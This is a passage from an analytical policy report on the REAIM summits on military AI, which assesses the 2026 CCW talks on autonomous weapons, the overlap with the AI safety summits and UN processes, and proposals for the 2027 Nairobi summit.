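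The group reached agreement on 5 September 2026. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. After more than a decade of argument about what counts as an autonomous weapon, a definition acceptable to Russia, the United States and China was real progress.

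It required concessions. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the last 15 hours of the talks and removed wording that would have required the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. That account rests on anonymous sources, but it is consistent with what both governments did in public that autumn. On 29 October, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea were the only states to vote against a First Committee resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument, while 163 states voted in favour (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

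Two proposals for the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November would have given that majority a timetable for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (a new binding annex to the convention) in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the question, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with the draft due in 2028.

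The conference kept the longer timetable and dropped the commitment to a protocol. Some formal meetings had already been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel did not. After negotiating overnight over a handful of words, the parties agreed at about 4 a.m. on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. They left the expert group to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

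Attendees disagreed about what the conference had achieved. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the parties had agreed to start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" in Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark said that states had settled for talking about the problem for a fourteenth year. Both accounts are fair, because the expert group has moved from listing the elements of an instrument to writing one, but the governments that opposed a treaty have conceded nothing on the point that matters most to them.

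### Whether REAIM had a hand in it

REAIM had at most an indirect influence on this outcome. The September text came from work under a mandate that the CCW's parties gave the group in November 2023. That was nine months after the summit in The Hague, but only about two weeks after the First Committee had approved Austria's first resolution on autonomous weapons by a large majority. Austria's resolution called for urgent action on the same weapons, and many governments saw the General Assembly as the place to go if the CCW failed. The resolution is therefore much more likely to have put pressure on the group than REAIM's Call to Action, which never mentions weapons.

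Austria kept up the pressure in 2025 with a resolution calling on the CCW to finish its work on the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. The resolution had 30 co-sponsors and passed the First Committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Guterres had also set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, the UN has worked on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but on military AI in general for only a few years.

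A Dutch chair connects the two processes only weakly. In den Bosch needed the consent of 128 parties, including Russia, which regards REAIM as illegitimate, and would have gained little by presenting the draft as a continuation of the summits. His skill may well have helped to produce the September text, which would be an achievement of Dutch diplomacy, but it would be an achievement of REAIM only if the summits had changed what governments were prepared to accept.

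The conduct of the main opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons suggests that the REAIM summits did not change the debate. The United States endorsed REAIM's first two documents but has not accepted a treaty under either Biden or Trump. Russia, which did most to weaken the November decision, has never taken part in REAIM, so the summits had no means of influencing it. The summits may have given officials from smaller states more knowledge and confidence in the Geneva talks. This is plausible, particularly for governments without AI specialists, but nobody has shown that it changed any state's position.

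### The dispute over forums

By the end of 2026, a government that wanted to follow military AI diplomacy had to keep up with the CCW's expert group, two sets of General Assembly resolutions, UNIDIR's new centre and REAIM, which will meet again in Nairobi in 2027. Just Security describes this fragmentation as a serious problem. Diplomats must already attend UN working groups on biological weapons, cyberspace and outer space, and states of all sizes struggle to take part properly. Spreading the discussion across several bodies risks confusion and lost momentum, and makes agreement on anything like a binding treaty less likely.

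Campaigners for a treaty have reason to object more strongly. Løvold reports that Stop Killer Robots urged states to reject any CCW mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". By that standard, a summit series that produces only voluntary documents is a distraction. It could even help opponents of a treaty. The United States and Russia have said they prefer voluntary guidelines on autonomous weapons to a protocol, and they could cite REAIM as an example of governments dealing with military AI through voluntary texts.

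The sponsors answer first that the CCW's mandate leaves out software that only recommends targets to an officer. Just Security expects them to add that REAIM complements the formal UN process by bringing in companies and others who have little place in it. They can also point to the United States, which boycotted the UN exchanges but sent a delegation to A Coruña. Just Security notes that Washington has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role.

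The voting record offers little evidence that REAIM has drawn governments away from a treaty. On consecutive days in October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons and 171 for the Dutch and South Korean text, so most governments evidently support both. Austria, Ireland and Panama, three of the seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations for 2027, had endorsed REAIM's Pathways to Action that February, though they had not endorsed its earlier Call to Action. They would hardly have joined then if they had thought REAIM was undermining their campaign. Russia and the United States did not need REAIM's example to oppose a protocol, since they had resisted binding rules for years before the first summit.

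The complaint about workload is harder to answer, because votes don't measure it. A small foreign ministry can vote for every resolution and still have only one disarmament official to send to the meetings that follow. Just Security proposes making a single UN working group the main forum, with REAIM concentrating on what the UN does badly, such as giving governments in the global south access to the companies that build the technology. The decisions of autumn 2026 move away from a single forum for now, since the structured dialogue will begin while the CCW's expert group still has two years of drafting ahead.

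## What does REAIM add beside the AI safety summits, and do analysts think it matters?

REAIM's clearest contribution is its focus on military AI. The AI safety summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England nine months after the meeting in The Hague, have dealt mainly with civilian AI. Analysts generally credit REAIM with drawing attention to military AI and involving smaller states. They disagree about how much this matters when its texts are voluntary and the strongest military powers stay away.

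### Military uses at the AI safety summits

The hosts of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 set a narrow agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an official introduction to the event, focuses on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. It names two dangers: that someone might misuse such a model, for example in a biological or cyber attack, and that people might lose control of advanced systems. The government explained why it was leaving bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums, but it did not mention military uses.

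Diplomacy may explain the omission. In August 2023 the British member of parliament Darren Jones wrote in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* that there was little hope of global consensus on military AI, and that the subject would be off the agenda if China attended. China did attend and signed the summit's declaration, but Jones was making a forecast rather than reporting a decision.

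South Korea hosted the second AI safety summit in May 2024 and the second REAIM summit four months later, both in Seoul, and kept their subjects separate. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) lists four main outcomes of the May summit, none of which concerns the conduct of armed forces. The two agendas overlap on one subject, the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*, the REAIM Blueprint mentions preventing AI from contributing to that spread, including to terrorist groups, which is close to the misuse that worried the hosts of the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

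The Paris summit of February 2025 came closest to combining AI safety and military AI. Its main statement, which 62 states signed, covered matters such as access to AI, jobs and sustainability, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), reports that 26 states, most of them European, also signed a separate declaration on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapons. The French armed forces ministry held its own conference on defence AI on the margins of the summit (Ministère des Armées, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*, 2025). Romansky, an HCSS analyst who spoke at the conference, thought that Paris had broken with the status quo by addressing military AI directly.

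It was a limited break. The weapons declaration attracted fewer than half as many states as the Seoul Blueprint, for which South Korea had announced 61 five months earlier, though human control of weapons is a more contentious subject than military AI in general. Harjani describes the next summit in the series, in New Delhi in February 2026, as "civilian-focused".

The UN has made the same distinction between civilian and military AI more formally. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restricts both to the "non‑military domain". REAIM therefore duplicates neither these bodies nor the AI safety summits, although it does overlap with the newer UN talks on military AI.

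### What the two series have left behind

| | REAIM | AI safety summits |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Armed forces' use of AI | Frontier AI at first, with a broader agenda of innovation and public benefit later |
| Size of the first summit | About 2,000 participants | About 100 participants planned |
| Companies | Attend, but only states endorse the documents | 16 companies made safety commitments in Seoul |
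| Bodies that grew out of the summits | An expert commission with an initial two-year term | An international network of AI safety institutes |

The AI safety summits have produced more lasting institutions and commitments than REAIM. In Seoul, ten states and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and a network of safety institutes held its first official meeting that November. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai, also promised in Seoul to work on reducing the risks of their most advanced models and to report on their progress. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led an international scientific report on those risks. REAIM has no comparable network for testing military systems, and no company has made a similar public promise to it.

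Those achievements did not guarantee follow-through. Bruun and colleagues record complaints that the Paris programme gave companies no clear chance to account for their commitments, and that the organisers had not invited Bengio to present the report in the official programme. The United States signed at Bletchley Park but refused to sign the main Paris statement, and a year later it declined to endorse REAIM's Pathways to Action in A Coruña. The A Coruña refusal therefore looks like part of a wider American policy and is weak evidence of a fault in REAIM itself.

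Some critics think the division between civilian and military AI is a mistake. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta point out in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that military systems often build on general-purpose models and that the same companies sell to both markets. They want military rules to start from principles states have already accepted for civilian AI. They also warn that talk of "responsible" AI can obscure the binding human rights law that already applies, for instance when an army trains a targeting system on data from mass surveillance.

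The technical point is sound, since a flaw in a commercial model can remain when a military headquarters uses it. But testing the model cannot settle how much time an officer needs to check a proposed target, or how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. If Jones was right about China, adding military questions to the safety summits could also have driven away an important participant. The case for closer links between the two series, with REAIM drawing on the safety institutes' methods and findings, is stronger than the case for a merger.

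### The case for REAIM

UNIDIR, which has advised every host, calls the summits "instrumental in catalyzing global momentum" on responsible military AI. Palayer and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute give more independent support, writing that the 2024 UN resolution carried over the spirit of the Blueprint. But they note that reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine had made the issue pressing for policymakers. Those wars would have drawn attention to military AI without any summit, so REAIM's contribution was to give governments a place to discuss it and a text to work from.

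REAIM has been less successful at creating a common language. After the Paris summit, Romansky thought one was emerging. Twenty months later, Romansky (2026) argued in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* that the people shaping military AI still lacked shared terms and shared data. "Autonomy", for example, means different things to a general, an engineer and a human rights lawyer.

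The regional consultations meet a real need by giving officials a chance to form a position before they have to defend it in Geneva or New York. When the UN Secretary-General asked for views on military AI, 31 member states replied, whereas 73 states had contributed to a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have less developed positions on military AI as a whole than on autonomous weapons. Kenya hosted the African consultations in 2024 and 2025 and is now preparing to host a summit, which suggests that the approach can turn a participant into an organiser. However, only three sub-Saharan governments have endorsed the Pathways so far.

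REAIM's access to companies also distinguishes it from the UN. Joris and colleagues report that most big technology companies in the military market did not actively participate in the UN's informal exchanges of June 2026, and that delegates paid little attention to companies' responsibilities. In A Coruña, by contrast, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a framework of responsible conduct for firms that supply military AI. Industry representatives, including collaborators from Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, attended a closed meeting beforehand.

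Access has not led to commitments so far. The framework is voluntary, and UNIDIR was still looking for partners to help develop it after the summit. Teeratanabodee (2023) complained in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain* that neither companies nor campaign groups took part in drafting the Call to Action, even though governments used the document to stress their importance.

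RSIS argues that REAIM remained relevant in 2026 despite the absence of the United States and China, because middle powers had started the process and could sustain it. This is a persuasive case that the summits can survive, but their effect on warfare depends on what those middle powers do with their own forces. France, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Ukraine have endorsed the Pathways, so REAIM could influence important armies even without the two superpowers. If enough of these governments demanded the same tests and records from suppliers, companies might adopt them for other customers too, although that is conjecture.

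### The case against

In 2023, Teeratanabodee mainly criticised states for merely inviting one another to act, and wanted each supporter of the Call to Action to draw up a national or regional plan, with the next summit reviewing progress. Teeratanabodee also objected that the Call to Action treated all military AI alike. The later documents met this objection, with the Blueprint singling out combat decision support, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations for attention. But neither the Blueprint nor the Pathways requires states to report on what they have done.

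Defenders of voluntary texts can reply that a treaty would attract fewer governments and take much longer. That justifies making the promises voluntary, but it doesn't justify leaving them unmonitored. The companies in Seoul included progress reporting in their voluntary promises, and REAIM could ask states to do the same without creating any legal duty.

Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, doubts that such agreements can have much effect in practice while the most powerful states openly sideline them. Pearson adds that battle rewards speed, while diplomacy is slow and needs political consensus. This is a strong argument against the claim that REAIM restrains the United States or China today, but a weaker reason for other governments to do nothing, since they must decide how to buy, test and use these systems whatever the superpowers do.

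Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, raises a different objection. In *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Ong argues that UN disarmament talks tend towards restriction, which puts off defence establishments that want to adopt AI quickly. Ong suggests that defence officials might achieve more by starting with modest cooperation, for example in testing. Ong cites the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore, as a precedent. Countries discussed protecting undersea infrastructure there in 2025 and launched an initiative on guiding principles a year later.

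This criticism applies less to REAIM than to the UN, because defence ministries have helped run REAIM from the beginning and its texts start from the premise that armies will use AI. Ong's approach also has a drawback that REAIM shares to some degree. Armed forces will readily cooperate on making systems more reliable, but they have less reason to agree on limits that would protect civilians at some military disadvantage to themselves.

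### What became of the Global Commission's advice

The Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) is a test of whether governments act on advice that REAIM itself commissioned. The 2023 summit tasked this independent body of experts with recommending short- and long-term steps to governments and others. South Korea launched the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025. The third summit was originally due that month, and its postponement gave governments more than four months to consider the findings.

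RSIS compared the report's five core recommendations with the Pathways to Action and found two of them there.

| Recommendation | In the Pathways? |
|---|---|
| Base responsible military AI on ethical principles and international law | Yes |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life cycle | Yes |
| Conclude a binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons | No |
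| Establish a permanent mechanism for dialogue | No |
| Create a central network of experts to share knowledge and build capacity | No |

RSIS also found that the Pathways broadly reflected the commission's three guiding principles, on international law, systematic design and testing, and informed human decisions. Even so, counting two of the five recommendations as adopted overstates the commission's influence. States had already affirmed international law and human responsibility in Seoul, a year before the report came out, and would probably have done so again in A Coruña without it. The Pathways took up none of the other three recommendations, which asked for something new.

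RSIS suggests this was partly because governments were wary of the resources needed to sustain new platforms. The idea of a permanent dialogue has partly survived, since the UN's First Committee voted in October 2026 for a "structured dialogue" on military AI. But the Secretary-General had already called for a dedicated UN process in June 2025, three months before the commission reported, so the vote is weak evidence of the commission's influence.

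### What armed forces have done

Analysts offer very little evidence that REAIM has changed military practice. RSIS and Harjani judge the summits mainly by their texts and who endorsed them. Neither names a policy, training course or procurement rule that a government adopted because of REAIM. UNIDIR's summary of the 2025 consultations describes existing national policies and gives figures on the assurances that matter when governments buy different kinds of military AI. This is useful for comparing governments, but it does not show that REAIM caused any of the policies.

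The gap in the evidence does not prove that nothing has changed. A defence ministry could copy a testing requirement from the Pathways into its contracts without citing it, and ten months is a short time in military procurement. Romansky's complaint about the lack of shared data also applies here. Without better information about which systems armies use and under what rules, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government has carried out its promises or only endorsed them.

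The war in Iran tests the declarations only indirectly. At the end of February 2026, just over three weeks after the A Coruña summit, the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in a strike that reportedly relied on detailed intelligence and real-time location analysis, according to Pearson. American forces also used the Maven system during the war. REAIM therefore did not keep two major users of military AI from relying on it in combat, but this does not show that endorsers ignore their promises, because neither country had endorsed the Pathways and Israel had not endorsed the Call to Action or the Blueprint either. The United States had endorsed the Blueprint in 2024, but that text allows AI in targeting if humans remain responsible and appropriately involved. Judging American conduct by it would require evidence of what officers knew, how they checked the software's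 output and who answered for mistakes.

### Nairobi and the alternatives to another declaration

Kenya announced on 19 June 2026 that it would host the next summit, in Nairobi in April 2027. Four months earlier, RSIS had been unsure whether there would be another summit. Harjani expects observers to treat the meeting, which follows India's summit on civilian AI, as a test of the global south's ability to shape AI diplomacy.

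Harjani argues that REAIM now has to show what it offers alongside the growing UN process, and that another declaration should not be its main aim. The UN's report and informal exchanges had not produced specific areas of consensus by the summer of 2026. REAIM could therefore focus on technical and policy questions that are poorly suited to the General Assembly, such as how AI affects military decisions or how testing can support regulation.

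Harjani's most promising proposal is for working groups to write guidelines on particular issues, an idea that comes from the lapsed American declaration. A group on testing could give a defence ministry guidelines to use in a contract, which the summits' general principles do not provide. But such groups need experts and money between summits, and governments' reluctance to pay for permanent bodies has already been an obstacle to the commission's advice.

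The second proposal, adapted from the commission's call for a permanent dialogue, is a permanent channel to industry. It would build on REAIM's main advantage over the UN and could give UNIDIR's framework a regular forum. It would be worth the trouble only if firms that supply the most advanced systems took part, and some of their largest military customers have not endorsed the Pathways.

Finally, Harjani suggests expanding the regional consultations into practical training, with regional organisations as partners. Participants in the 2025 consultations raised the idea, and it suits a Kenyan host. Training would help governments with few specialists question suppliers and negotiate better contracts, though it would do little to change how the most advanced armies fight.

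Kenya could use Teeratanabodee's 2023 suggestion to check whether states keep the promises they have already made, by asking each state that endorsed the Pathways to bring to Nairobi a short account of the rules it has changed since A Coruña. None of the other proposals would show this by itself.
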